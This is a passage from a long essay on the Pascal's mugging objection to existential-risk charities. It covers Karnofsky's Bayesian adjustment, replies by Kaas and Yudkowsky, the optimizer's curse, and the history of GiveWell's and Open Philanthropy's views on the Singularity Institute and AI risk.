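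To stop the mugger, the log error has to grow with the claim too. If s equals ln X, a claim of a million could easily have a true value of 1 or a trillion. The adjusted median is then 1.07, and larger claims bring it closer to 1. Errors can be large. GiveWell corrected the published deworming figure by a factor of 96, and if estimates were typically that far off, the adjusted median for a claim of a million would be about 1.9.

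Whether the error should grow depends on where the number came from. With s fixed at 2, a claim of a million counts as evidence of about 23 billion to 1 for a value of a million over a value of 1. That might be fair for a measurement from a well-understood instrument, but it is absurd for a stranger's word. Because the mugger can raise his number without producing more evidence, the adjustment gives a good reason to refuse him, provided that large effects are rare enough to begin with. A charity that supports a large estimate with data is in a different position, because the data would probably have looked different if the estimate were wrong.

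### A reply on behalf of existential risk charities

Steven Kaas's *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013) is the most detailed case against applying Karnofsky's argument to existential risk. MIRI, which had a stake in the answer, paid for the work, and Karnofsky gave feedback on it.

Kaas first granted that Karnofsky had a point, and illustrated it with an imaginary Center for Inventing Metawidgets. A donor starts with a probability of 0.4999 that metawidgets are impossible and a donation achieves nothing, 0.5 that they have some modest use worth 1, and 0.0001 that they do something like curing lung cancer, worth 100. The modest use adds 0.5 to the donation's expected value and the cure adds 0.01. The donor then gets an analysis that finds the right answer half of the time and otherwise picks one of the three answers at random. If the analysis gives a value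 of 100, that result is four times as likely if the true value is 100 (2/3) as if it isn't (1/6). The cure's contribution rises to about 0.04, so the donation's expected value rises only from 0.51 to 0.54.

The example works because the cure is so improbable for its size. If the cure were worth 10,000 at the same probability, it would contribute twice as much as the modest use before the analysis and eight times as much afterwards. Kaas mainly asked whether donors have any reason to think the huge benefits of preventing a catastrophe are improbable enough for their size.

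Kaas also warned against counting a prior twice. Karnofsky's formula is meant for raw estimates, but an analyst who distrusts implausibly good results may already have lowered the figure. If the analyst has cut a raw estimate of 10 to 5, a reader with the same prior who applies the formula will wrongly halve it again, to 2.5. Kaas didn't think his case depended on this, since people's priors can differ by much more than a factor of two.

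Kaas then tried a prior with a fatter tail that still met Karnofsky's condition that the probability of an impact of at least X should fall faster than X rises. He measured impact in lives saved per million dollars, with a minimum of 10, and made the probability of at least X proportional to X<sup>−1.5</sup>. One programme in 1,000 then saves at least 1,000 lives, the figure he used for international aid, and one in a million saves at least 100,000, the figure he used for existential risk work. The larger benefit is 100 times as great but 1,000 times as rare, so its size multiplied by its probability is a tenth as large, and evidence ten times as strong would make up the difference.

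A prior of one in a million is less forbidding than it sounds because, as Kaas pointed out, most of those million programmes aren't even attempting anything so valuable, and a donor can quickly rule them out. Under the same prior distribution, a mugger needs much stronger evidence. If he promises a googol lives per million dollars, he starts out behind international aid by a factor of more than 10<sup>48</sup>, and has only his word to make up the difference. So a donor can be sceptical enough to turn the mugger away and still be open to persuasion by an existential risk charity.

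Kaas tested whether someone could reasonably hold a prior so extreme that no such charity could persuade him with a thought experiment about a magic coin. The coin always lands heads if humanity has a vast future that we could save from destruction, and is otherwise fair. Most people would start to believe in that future after a few dozen heads. Forty heads in a row are evidence of about a trillion to one, so anyone they would convince must have started with a probability of at least about one in a trillion.

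Kaas's real example was the search for dangerous asteroids. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in 100 million years, or a one-in-a-million chance per century. If every such impact would kill everyone, removing the risk for a century saves, in expectation, about 10,000 of the people now alive and a millionth of humanity's future. Surveys had ruled out an imminent impact of this size for roughly $100 million, so each $10,000 saved about one life and one part in 10<sup>10</sup> of the future. Kaas assumed that the best international aid saved a life for about $1,000, or ten lives for $10,000. The surveys were as good a buy as aid if humanity's future is worth about ten times as much as the lives of everyone now alive.

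The asteroid figures are good evidence that a donation can do enormous good through a tiny change in probability. They don't show that other existential risk charities can do the same, because astronomers can count craters and asteroids, and nobody has a comparable record for dangers that have never occurred. Kaas nevertheless applied the same arithmetic to an estimate that AI risk research saved eight lives per dollar. The research would do worse than international aid at saving people now alive only if the estimate had less than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

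Karnofsky had defended his narrow prior by pointing to all the past schemes that could have claimed enormous value on paper but achieved little. Kaas replied that this record is weaker evidence than it looks. For example, if ten schemes were each correctly estimated to have a 10% chance of success, all ten would still fail about 35% of the time.

### Karnofsky's answer

In the comments, Karnofsky wrote that he had always agreed with the title of Kaas's essay. He thought the possibility of a vast gain neither rules a charity out nor shows that it is a good one. His adjustment counts against a charity that appeals to the size of the stakes but gives donors little reason to think it can achieve anything. He thought donors should support an existential risk charity if it makes a strong overall case for its likely impact, beyond the observation that even a tiny probability of success would imply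 a high expected value.

He also said that his prior applied to how much better one action is than another, and denied that it made any particular event extremely improbable. Suppose one action has a 10<sup>−10</sup> chance of saving 10<sup>30</sup> lives and another has a 50% chance of saving one. The first saves 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> times as many lives in expectation. A donor could accept both probabilities and still doubt that the first action is that much better, because saving one person may have large effects that the calculation leaves out.

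Beckstead had made a similar suggestion under the same essay. If ordinary good deeds also influence the distant future, a long future makes them more valuable too, so a narrow prior on the differences between charities no longer implies that humanity is doomed. He added that a few spectacular successes don't refute such a prior. Some shares have risen enormously, but this doesn't show investors could have known in advance that those shares were cheap.

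Kaas had tried to estimate one of these side effects. He supposed that a poor country of 100 million people brings forward the settlement of space by a month in total, or about 26 milliseconds per person. Delaying settlement by a year loses, at worst, around one part in several billion of the galaxies humanity could reach. Saving one life would then be worth only about one part in a billion billion of the future. But economic growth might also raise or lower the risk of extinction, which could matter much more than the timing. Kaas agreed with Beckstead that once such effects are included, the gap between direct work on existential risk and other effective ways of saving lives is no longer astronomical.

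Karnofsky replied that he had never recommended double-counting. He said an analyst might put some doubts into the calculation, such as knowing that only 10% of a certain kind of study can be replicated, and leave others to the prior. He had also redone his analysis with log-normal distributions and found that the picture "didn't change much". He gave no figures, and the outcome would depend heavily on how fast he let the error grow.

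He said he would pay $100 for a 1/N chance of saving N lives, however large N is, if the calculation were well supported. So he objected to multiplying a large payoff by a small probability that somebody had more or less made up, not to small probabilities as such. This is much easier to defend than the bell curve argument, but much less decisive, because a donor has to examine each charity's case before knowing whether the objection applies.

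### A penalty on claims of great influence

Karnofsky's prior came from experience of what actions usually achieve. The economist Robin Hanson suggested another reason to doubt the mugger, which is that very few people can decide the fate of a vast number of others. If a handful of people decide the fate of X people, the chance that someone chosen at random from that world is one of them is only about a handful in X. Yudkowsky allowed for ten people sharing responsibility for an outcome, and for ten such outcomes in each person's life, which makes the chance at most 100/X. He called this a "leverage penalty".

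If the penalty sets the probability of saving X lives at 1/X, the expected benefit is one life whether X is a thousand or a googolplex, so the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer. But saving one life in expectation for five dollars would still be a bargain. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky imagines a victim who notices this and talks the mugger down to a penny. A donor must also add up the chances of saving X lives, X + 1 lives and so on, each worth one life in expectation, and the total is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combined the penalty with the usual penalty for complicated hypotheses, so that the sum would be finite.

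Yudkowsky's Muggle, named after the Harry Potter word for someone without magic, tells the mugger that there is a one in a googolplex chance that the mugger can save a googolplex lives. The mugger tears open the sky and offers to rearrange the planets. The Muggle agrees that this is remarkable, but still won't pay. Overcoming his prior would require about a googol bits of evidence, more than any brain can take in, so he would always find it more likely that his neurons had produced the scene by accident.

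A few days later, a colleague at his physics institute shows him simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data. If they were true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. His prior about how much good he can do rules out anyone alive today having so much influence, so he rejects the equations despite the evidence for them.

Karnofsky's bell curve has the same fault, as Shulman's example of smallpox vaccination showed. The log-normal prior gives very large benefits a far higher probability. Under it, a benefit 1,000 times the typical one has a probability of about one in 400 billion, which a good set of measurements could overcome.

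Yudkowsky found that the leverage penalty need not produce a Muggle if the victim follows Bayes's rule. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth than if he is lying. The probability that he will save X people then rises from 1/X to 1 billion/X, so the offer is worth a billion lives in expectation and the victim should pay. The victim's response depends on the strength of the evidence, not on the number of lives promised.

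Yudkowsky was uneasy about a person who hands over money while still calling the mugger's story almost infinitely improbable. He thought anyone who sees strong evidence for something with a prior of 10<sup>−100</sup> should ask whether that prior was a mistake. He offered the combined penalty as his best current idea and called the problem "wide-open".

For existential risk, the penalty is large, but evidence can overcome it. Yudkowsky supposed that the reachable universe could support about 10<sup>80</sup> centuries of life, and that its fate depends on the hundred billion or so people who have lived on Earth. The prior probability of being one of them is around 10<sup>−68</sup>, which takes 226 bits of evidence to overcome. He thought that looking around a room provides enough, because hardly anyone else in such a universe would see the same things. Commenting on Kaas's essay, however,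 he suggested that the penalty might make it most likely that our apparent importance comes from living in a simulation run by our descendants, in which case we have much less influence than we think.

Kaas also argued that a donor who is unsure whether Hanson's reasoning is correct must give some probability to its being wrong, and if the penalty doesn't apply, the mugger's offer is as overwhelming as ever. The same difficulty affects Karnofsky's prior. A donor who is 99.99% sure of it must still consider the 0.01% chance that it is wrong. A prior with a fatter tail might then be correct, and that possibility could dominate the whole calculation. To be safe from the mugger, the donor has to be practically certain that his prior is right.

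A later EA Forum post, *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, defends this sort of certainty as the most promising way to justify refusing to hand over one's wallet. It concedes that donors with such priors might still take some long-shot gambles and could find evidence strong enough to overcome the penalty.

### The optimizer's curse

Even without a mugger, anyone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value from many should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse. Suppose that several programmes are equally good, and that unbiased estimates of their value have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be too high by about 1.5 on average with ten programmes, and by about 2.5 with 100. The same applies to someone who compares many causes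 and picks the one with the largest estimate.

Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) quotes Smith and Winkler's remedy, which is to adjust every estimate before choosing, much as Karnofsky does. If all the options have the same prior and the same error, this lowers the decision-maker's expectations but doesn't change his choice. It changes the choice when some estimates are much less reliable than others, as when a donor compares bed nets with preventing extinction.

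Chris Smith, who wrote the 2019 essay, had worked at GiveWell for about two and a half years and for most of that time was the main person responsible for its cost-effectiveness analyses. He thought the remedy might work very well for an organization with many past estimates and a precise record of how each project turned out. Charity evaluators rarely have this, because nobody has rigorously measured the effects of most programmes and some causes are too new to have a record.

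He didn't think donors could fill the gap with guesses. When he tried to estimate the probability that somebody would develop a working computer copy of a human brain in his lifetime, he thought of one in 10,000, then one in 100, and settled on one in 1,000 as a compromise. Treating all possibilities as equally likely is sometimes harmless, as when you know a friend is one block away but not in which direction, but it can be dangerous when you are deciding whether to triple a vitamin dose.

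Chris Smith was also sceptical of Karnofsky's claim to have a prior in his head that he couldn't write down. Anyone who can draw a prior can put it into the formula, however poorly justified. If Karnofsky couldn't draw his, Smith suspected that Karnofsky's intuitions were not really a prior, and that calling the process "Bayesian" made ordinary critical thinking sound like a mathematical method. Much like Karnofsky, he still advised looking at an opportunity through several different models and testing them where results come quickly.

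This criticism also weakens the case for ignoring large estimates. If nobody can supply a well-grounded prior, nobody can show whether an estimate for existential risk work should shrink to nothing or stand. A commenter on another EA Forum post, *How much do you believe your results*, observed that heavy discounts are justified only if the errors in the estimates are about as large as the real differences between programmes. If a few programmes are vastly better than the rest, ordinary errors do little to hide them.

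Suppose a rough estimate puts a programme at 10,000 times the value of a typical one, and such estimates are typically off by a factor of 100 in either direction. Under the log-normal version of the formula, the adjusted estimate depends heavily on how much programmes really differ in value.

| Spread of the middle 95% of programmes | Adjusted median | Adjusted expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 10 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
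| Factor of 10,000 | 6.3 | 53 |
| Factor of 100 million | 100 | 20,000 |

If spectacular programmes are rare, we should discount the estimate enormously. With the widest spread, the expected value is twice the original estimate, because the programme could be even better than claimed and the prior does little to rule that out. Barry attributed the two narrower spreads to Giving What We Can and GiveWell. Karnofsky's argument doesn't specify the prior, so it can't settle which spread is right.

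## How did AI risk charities come to be called Pascalian?

The figure of eight lives per dollar in Kaas's reply to Karnofsky came from Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Singularity Institute. She presented it in New York in October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, the Institute's annual conference. *Singularity Summit 2009* (Orban, 2009) reproduces the programme, which lists her talk as "How much it matters to know what matters: A back of the envelope calculation".

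### Eight lives per dollar

Salamon wanted people to write down rough estimates before making large decisions. She gave the example of people who spend four years in medical school without first comparing salaries. According to an unsympathetic live blog by The New Atlantis (2009), she put the risk from AI at 7%, which the blogger took to mean a 7% chance of the world ending, and the number of lives affected at about 7 billion. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of 490 million lives. After several more steps, which the blogger complained she rushed through, she concluded that half a day of work on the problem would save "something like 800 lives", and that $100 of funding would save about as many.

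Her figures imply that a $100 donation lowers the chance of extinction by about one in nine million, since it would save 800 out of 7 billion people in expectation. At that rate, the Institute's 2009 budget of $541,080 would have reduced the risk from 7% to about 6.94%, and $61 million would have eliminated it.

Salamon's estimate reminded people of Pascal because the payoff was so large. In the same year GiveWell expected the health charity VillageReach to save lives for under $1,000 each, so her figure made AI risk research up to 8,000 times as good as one of the best charities GiveWell could find. But a 7% risk isn't minute, and 7 billion was roughly the number of people then alive, so she hadn't inflated the payoff by counting future generations. The estimate's weakness is its assumption about how much the money would lower the risk. Nobody had measured the effect of this kind of research,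 and an error there changes the result in proportion.

Salamon told the audience not to trust the calculation too much, and to redo it more carefully if the stakes seemed high. She also said she had discussed it with many people and that the bargain "seems robust", since a more gradual arrival of powerful AI might make the result only ten times smaller. In 2013 a critic republished the figure as the number of lives saved per dollar given to MIRI, as the Institute was by then called. Defenders objected that she had estimated the value of AI risk work in general. But Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, did not think the estimate was robust. Salamon agreed with him, and said her own estimate was now lower, though still high.

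Other people who tried the exercise got different answers. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, a post inspired by the talk, gave a 20% chance to AI arriving quickly through a clean theory of intelligence and a 60% chance to a slow, messy development. According to the post, the Institute's work might help in the first case but would do harm in the second by discouraging safety work on the messy kind of system, so the work's expected value could be negative.

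The estimate of eight lives per dollar came up again in the summer of 2011, when the Singularity Institute (2011) appealed for donations on LessWrong and offered to match them up to $125,000. One reader, Peter Wildeford, called the estimate "an awful, awful lot" and said he would give to the Institute if it was true. Another reader thought a back-of-the-envelope calculation with such a high result was probably wrong. That August, Karnofsky published his formula, which put the same suspicion in mathematical terms.

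### "No sense of an event's probability"

People had already asked Karnofsky several times what he thought of the Institute. He answered in June 2010 in a short GiveWell blog post, *Singularity Summit* (2010). He believed that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and regretted that many people laughed off any discussion of them. He did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for donors, but he planned to attend that year's summit and said he might change his mind in either direction.

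In the comments, Paul Crowley asked how any charity that helps people alive today could match one that reduces existential risk even by a fairly small amount. Karnofsky agreed with the literal claim and said he would invest a lot in a project that cut the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1%. But he saw "an enormous gulf" between that and the conclusion that existential risk charities are the best to support, because no proposal he had heard convinced him that it would help humanity survive more than ordinary good works do. It also bothered him that the arguments would have sounded just as good whatever the facts about the world, the plan or the people carrying it out.

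Beckstead, a critic of Karnofsky's 2011 essays, suspected that Karnofsky was rejecting probabilities just because they were small. He found it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations could lower the chance of an existential catastrophe by one in a billion, and he didn't consider that a Pascal's mugging. With 7 billion people alive, that reduction would save about seven of them in expectation, not counting anyone born later.

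Karnofsky used "Pascal's mugging" for a situation in which he had "no sense of an event's probability", except that it seemed very unlikely, and somebody argued that he should invest because the hypothetical payoff was huge. He had no objection to a probability as low as one in a billion, provided he had high confidence in the number.

Beckstead replied that you can be unsure of a probability and still be confident that it is above some level. He didn't know how likely the copper market was to do really well in 30 years, but he would put the odds at one in 1,000 or better. He thought people could set similar lower limits on the probability of many existential risks, and that if a donor could then reduce those risks even slightly, the comparison with a mugging would fail.

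Karnofsky answered that he could set no such lower limit on the Institute's chance of success, not even 10<sup>−(3^^^^3)</sup>. If he took that figure seriously as a probability, no evidence could ever change his mind, which is the problem with Yudkowsky's Muggle. But he had said he was open to changing his mind, so his answer makes more sense as a refusal to name any number. He accepted that anyone confident of a chance above 0.01% should reach a different conclusion.

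Beckstead's lower limits were for the probability of the dangers, while Karnofsky doubted that this particular charity could do anything about them. As Karnofsky uses the term, the same appeal might be a "mugging" for a donor who can't judge the Institute's chances and a sound proposal for one who can.

### Two conversations in 2011

In 2011 Karnofsky met with Jasen Murray of the Institute. Vassar, who was the Institute's president when Karnofsky first looked into it, had arranged the meeting. Karnofsky asked about endorsements and about how the Institute tested its own abilities, and got the impression that it had no use for more money. Its representatives later indicated that it did, but in January 2012 he wrote that they had not been interested in specifying how it would use the money. A defender of the Institute complained that Murray only ran a summer programme for students and knew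 nothing about the Institute's funding needs. Karnofsky replied that Vassar had chosen Murray for the meeting and had corrected the notes before publication.

Karnofsky had a more substantial discussion with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped build Skype and supported the Institute. In the transcript published by GiveWell (2011), Tallinn quoted a Google developer who found it annoying to admit that Yudkowsky was right but urged fellow AI developers to listen to him. Tallinn hoped that researchers would develop safety tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that shut an AI down if it starts to behave abnormally. He conceded that the value of such tools was hard to estimate because nobody knew when anyone would need them. Karnofsky said that this was exactly his issue, and that some of the Institute's work seemed to him like trying to design Facebook before anyone had the internet,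 or even a computer.

### The 2012 assessment

Karnofsky (2012) set out his full case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a May 2012 post explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the charity. He discussed Pascal's mugging in a short section near the end, headed "But if there's even a chance …". The post became the most-upvoted article in LessWrong's history up to then, according to Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*.

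Supporters had often told Karnofsky that the Institute's goal was so important that funding it would be a good investment even if its probability of success was tiny. They said this would hold even if its arguments were weak and its staff less capable than one would like. Karnofsky called this a form of Pascal's mugging and referred readers to his two 2011 essays. He said the most prominent people associated with the Institute also rejected the argument. He thought the issue was central to many of the differences between the Institute's supporters and GiveWell's.

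Most of the post is about whether the Institute's plan would work. The Institute expected that somebody would eventually build an AI far more intelligent than people, which would pursue some goal so effectively that nobody could stop it. The Institute therefore wanted a theory for making such an AI "Friendly", meaning that its goals would be reasonably compatible with what humans want. Karnofsky had three main objections.

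He thought switching on such an AI would be extremely dangerous even if its makers believed they had made it Friendly. If 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof, he would still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct mistakes along the way.

He also thought that the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent would work out the best action and carry it out. He argued that almost all existing software worked like Google Maps, and that a very powerful tool might even help people solve the problem of Friendliness. He had found almost nothing by the Institute that explained why advanced AI would have to be an agent. If the Institute's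 work encouraged people to build agents, it could make a catastrophe more likely.

His third objection was that the Institute's scenario required many things to go a particular way, including a sudden jump to an AI that surpassed people in every relevant respect. He thought specialised AI might change the world so much before then that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He estimated an over 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

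Those numbers are pessimistic but not Pascalian, since they leave up to a 10% chance that the Institute was working on something that mattered. Karnofsky also listed more familiar doubts, such as whether powerful AI was near and whether it would attack people. He wrote that if those had been the only objections, he would have found the Institute's scenario likely enough to justify investment.

The possibility that a charity will do harm is a better objection to the "even a chance" argument than any discount. If a charity is more likely to raise the risk of extinction than to lower it, higher stakes make donating to it worse. Ian Turner, a reader of the 2010 post, had already asked Crowley what would happen if a charity trying to reduce existential risk ended up causing the end of life.

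Karnofsky's remaining complaints were about the organization. It had few impressive endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he found no statement from either agreeing with its specific views. He thought its staff considered themselves unusually rational without good evidence and avoided tests that might have shown otherwise. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. But he admired the staff's sincerity and had a good impression of the new leadership. Muehlhauser, who read a draft, generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had not yet answered clearly in writing.

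Karnofsky still considered the reduction of existential risk relatively promising for philanthropy, and suggested that committed donors put their money in a fund for future grants in the area. By 2016, when he wrote Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he had come to take the Institute's concerns much more seriously. He recalled there that the lack of endorsements had been the most important fact for him. He had assumed that the relevant experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to publish, and the distinction between tools and agents was his best guess at what those were.

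### The Institute's side

Yudkowsky had complained about comparisons with Pascal's wager in March 2009, before Salamon's talk. *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* opens with a lunchtime conversation in which he mentioned the possibility of an infinite future and somebody asked whether that was a form of Pascal's wager. He often heard the same question about cryonics, which is freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them.

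He replied that the wager fails because the Christian God is extremely improbable, not because the payoff is large. But he thought cryonics and physical laws that permit an endless future each deserved a substantial probability, regardless of the payoff.

Some of his readers defended the question. One pointed out that an advocate of cryonics may promise a thousand extra years of life without even roughly calculating the odds, and that it is then reasonable to bring up Pascal. Another suggested that people who promise great benefits from a costly and implausible plan are often deluded or trying to exploit you, and will have plenty of persuasive but invalid arguments. If so, it may be safer not to examine those arguments. That rule would protect you from a mugger, but it would also lead you to dismiss true claims that sound strange.

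Yudkowsky later wrote a comment headed *PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*. A reader answered that when the payoff is finite, the trick works only if the victim puts the probability too high, and he gave one in 2,000 as an example of a "silly high" prior. The objection is a good one, since Bostrom's Pascal lost his wallet by making this mistake. A charity therefore can't rebut the charge of being Pascalian just by quoting a respectable probability, and must also show where the number came from.

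The Institute's researchers did argue that the danger was likely. Salamon gave both the opening and closing talks at the 2009 summit. In the opening talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, she said that almost any AI far more intelligent than people would destroy them unless its designers specifically prevented it. She reasoned that most goals are easier to achieve by using the matter in people and their surroundings for something else. She said much less about the remedy. She thought controlling such an AI would be difficult, but that researchers could make gradual progress through moral psychology and theoretical computer science. She didn't estimate how likely they were to succeed.

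### The Vox article

The charge reached a wider public in 2015, when the journalist Dylan Matthews wrote in Vox about an effective altruism conference. He had left the conference worried, largely because of the attention given to AI. Attendees had told him that reducing the risk from AI was enormously important even if the probability of success was arbitrarily small. Matthews called this argument a Pascal's mugging, an idea he credited to Bostrom, and used the comparison to question donations to MIRI.

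He argued that this reasoning only works if you can tell a probability of 10<sup>−15</sup> from one of 10<sup>−50</sup>, and that surely nobody can. The two feel the same to someone making a guess, but they give very different expected values. If 10<sup>40</sup> future lives are at stake, a donation with a 10<sup>−15</sup> chance of saving them is worth 10<sup>25</sup> lives in expectation, far more than anything else a donor could do. With a 10<sup>−50</sup> chance, it is worth a ten-billionth of one life.

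This argument is a convincing answer to the people he had spoken to, because someone who says that any probability will do has no way to tell a good plan from a useless one. But it doesn't work against someone who has grounds for a much higher probability, as Beckstead had explained to Karnofsky five years earlier. If you are confident that the chance is above one in a million, you don't need to know how 10<sup>−15</sup> differs from 10<sup>−50</sup>.

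A reply published soon afterwards made much the same point. Matthews had doubted that human-level AI was possible, that intelligence alone would let a machine dominate people, and that an AI would be an agent rather than a tool. The reply's author thought these were reasons to be uncertain, and that an uncertain person should guess nearer 50% than 10<sup>−15</sup>. Matthews had offered no argument that the chance of doing useful safety research was below one in 100. The author also pointed out that MIRI's own founder had invented the mugging, and that MIRI had disowned the argument years before.

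The reply is right about Matthews's evidence, but its use of 50% is hasty. Even odds may be a sensible default for a simple question, such as whether human-level AI is possible, but not for whether one more donation will prevent a catastrophe, which depends on many further conditions.

Matthews had two other complaints about AI risk work. He thought it might backfire, since studying AI could bring dangerous AI closer, and he found it suspicious that computer scientists had concluded the best way to save the world was computer science. The reply answered that much of the work was political or strategic, and that critics would have called the same people unqualified if they had not been computer scientists. One commenter added that Matthews had mainly been writing about the movement as a whole, including its lack of diversity and how some members who worried about extinction treated those who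 worked on poverty.

### Who argued from a tiny chance?

Karnofsky and Matthews both reported hearing the Pascalian argument, and neither attributed it to the Institute's leading researchers. In his 2016 recollections, Karnofsky wrote that most of the supporters he met largely shared his low opinion of the Institute's plans and abilities, but argued that even "an infinitesimal chance of success" would make it the best charity. For some time he thought this was his main disagreement with them, although Open Philanthropy also records his view that the Institute itself had consistently opposed such arguments. He named none of the supporters, so nobody can check how many there were or exactly what they said.

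Public statements by the Institute's own people fit his account. Yudkowsky had held since 2007 that nobody should pay the mugger. When Karnofsky published his 2011 essay, Vassar told him he was attacking a straw man. In its fundraising appeal that summer, the Institute listed its conference and papers and quoted Thiel on how much a small amount of money could achieve there, but it did not ask anyone to give on the basis of a tiny chance.

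Salamon's estimate comes closest to an exception, because it is easy to turn into the argument that the Institute rejected. Suppose a donor suspects that Salamon was too optimistic by a factor of 1,000. Research on AI risk would then save a life for $125, still far below GiveWell's upper limit of $1,000 for VillageReach. A donor who keeps discounting the estimate and still finds AI ahead may decide that the exact probability hardly matters, which is the Pascalian argument. Salamon didn't argue this, since she started from a 7% risk and advised her audience to recalculate. But neither she nor her colleagues had given donors a well-supported estimate of how much donations would reduce that risk, which Karnofsky had found missing in 2010.

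## How did Open Philanthropy answer the charge in 2016?

In May 2016 Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would make the risks of advanced AI a major priority for the year. He still rejected arguments that rest on a tiny chance of a vast payoff. But he now believed that AI had at least a 10% chance of transforming the world within twenty years, and that he had investigated the question thoroughly enough to act on that figure. He also wrote a long account of how his views had changed and summarized it on Open Philanthropy's blog in September.

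### A conversation with MIRI

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky wrote that key staff at MIRI and at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group in Oxford, "do not make much, if any, recourse" to arguments like Pascal's mugging. He said they generally expected to give positive reasons for thinking their main scenarios fairly likely, though this might sometimes mean a probability of only "at least 1%" or "at least 10%". He cited one conversation that had helped persuade him of this.

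Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed existential risk strategy on 16 January 2014. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) includes a summary that Karnofsky wrote and the other two edited. Karnofsky thought many people who wanted to work on global catastrophes were "right for the wrong reasons". He suspected that the field did need more money, but thought these people had reached that conclusion through a kind of Pascal's mugging, without finding out what other funders already supported. All three agreed that multiplying big payoffs by small probabilities was not the best way to decide.

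In Open Philanthropy's transcript *01 16 2014 conversation on existential risk* (2014), Yudkowsky asked Karnofsky where he had come across the mugging argument. Karnofsky said he used to criticize MIRI's strategy to its supporters, who would reply "yeah, but if there's even a chance…", and that this always ended the discussion. People kept telling him that because they had no idea whether something would happen, they had to assume at least a one in 1,000 chance. He found this absurd but wasn't certain he could explain why. Yudkowsky said he had tried to explain to people what was wrong with it.

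Karnofsky had three people in mind, all of whom had argued this way between about 2007 and 2009. The published transcript conceals their names, but Muehlhauser agreed that they "certainly aren't random people", and Yudkowsky said he had asked one of them to stop telling people about low-probability arguments. So MIRI's leaders rejected the Pascalian argument themselves but knew people who used it.

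Karnofsky also blamed "Astronomical Waste", in which Bostrom argued that so many people could live in the future that reducing existential risk should take priority over almost everything else. The essay didn't discuss whether anyone was already working on this. Yudkowsky reread it and found nothing incorrect, but wished Bostrom had added that charities working directly on existential risk aren't necessarily the best way to reduce it.

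Yudkowsky said he considered AI a "mainline, greater than 50 percent chunk of probability", rather than an unlikely extreme. He mentioned the figure in passing, during an argument about how to choose between worldviews. Karnofsky had said that he gives roughly equal weight to views that seem about equally plausible, even if acting on one of them could save vastly more lives. Yudkowsky objected with an imaginary lottery ticket that pays its buyer $1 but has a one in 100,000 chance of costing someone else $1 million. The expected loss is $10 for every dollar gained, yet he thought altruists who followed Karnofsky's rule would buy every ticket.

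Karnofsky disagreed with the charge, partly because he treated well-supported probabilities differently from guesses. He was willing to base a decision on a large number if he understood where it came from. He had told Kaas much the same.

The conversation is good evidence that Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser didn't rely on tiny probabilities, but much weaker evidence that the danger is likely, because Yudkowsky didn't defend his figure of more than 50% when he gave it. Karnofsky still thought that human-level AI, if anyone built it, was "overwhelmingly likely to end up being a good thing". Even so, when Yudkowsky asked him how much money he would need before funding work on risks such as AI and bioterrorism, Karnofsky answered "less than Good Ventures has".

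### What changed his mind

Karnofsky's belief that experts had unpublished arguments against MIRI began to weaken in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's concerns, or afraid of looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have specific reasons for dismissing them.

Karnofsky's biggest surprise was the response to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He had skimmed it before it came out and thought its message very similar to MIRI's, though more clearly and carefully stated. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, it received a great deal of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", that of giving AI systems objectives that match human values. Karnofsky found the published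 criticisms unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher use anything like his own argument that advanced AI could be a tool rather than an agent. He also heard from friends that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues, so those colleagues could hardly have had an unpublished rebuttal.

An AI safety conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 reinforced this impression. The open letter that followed was worded so broadly that Karnofsky didn't consider it a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. But he concluded that he had been wrong about the hidden counterarguments. In September 2016, he wrote in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* that no academic or other field could be considered "the locus of relevant expertise" on these risks.

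This was a good reason to stop counting the experts' silence against MIRI, but it doesn't show that MIRI was right. If nobody is an expert on the danger, no experts have confirmed it either. Karnofsky's search for critics was also incomplete. In early 2016 Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers to talk and spoke to 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected, but a few prominent researchers it thought might be highly sceptical declined.

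Advances in AI weakened the tool argument. Karnofsky came to think that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible, might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. He had also guessed that people would generally be able to understand an AI's workings, but deep learning, which fits very complex models to large amounts of data, made it hard to see how a system reached its answers. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, but saw a greater risk that it would prove unworkable.

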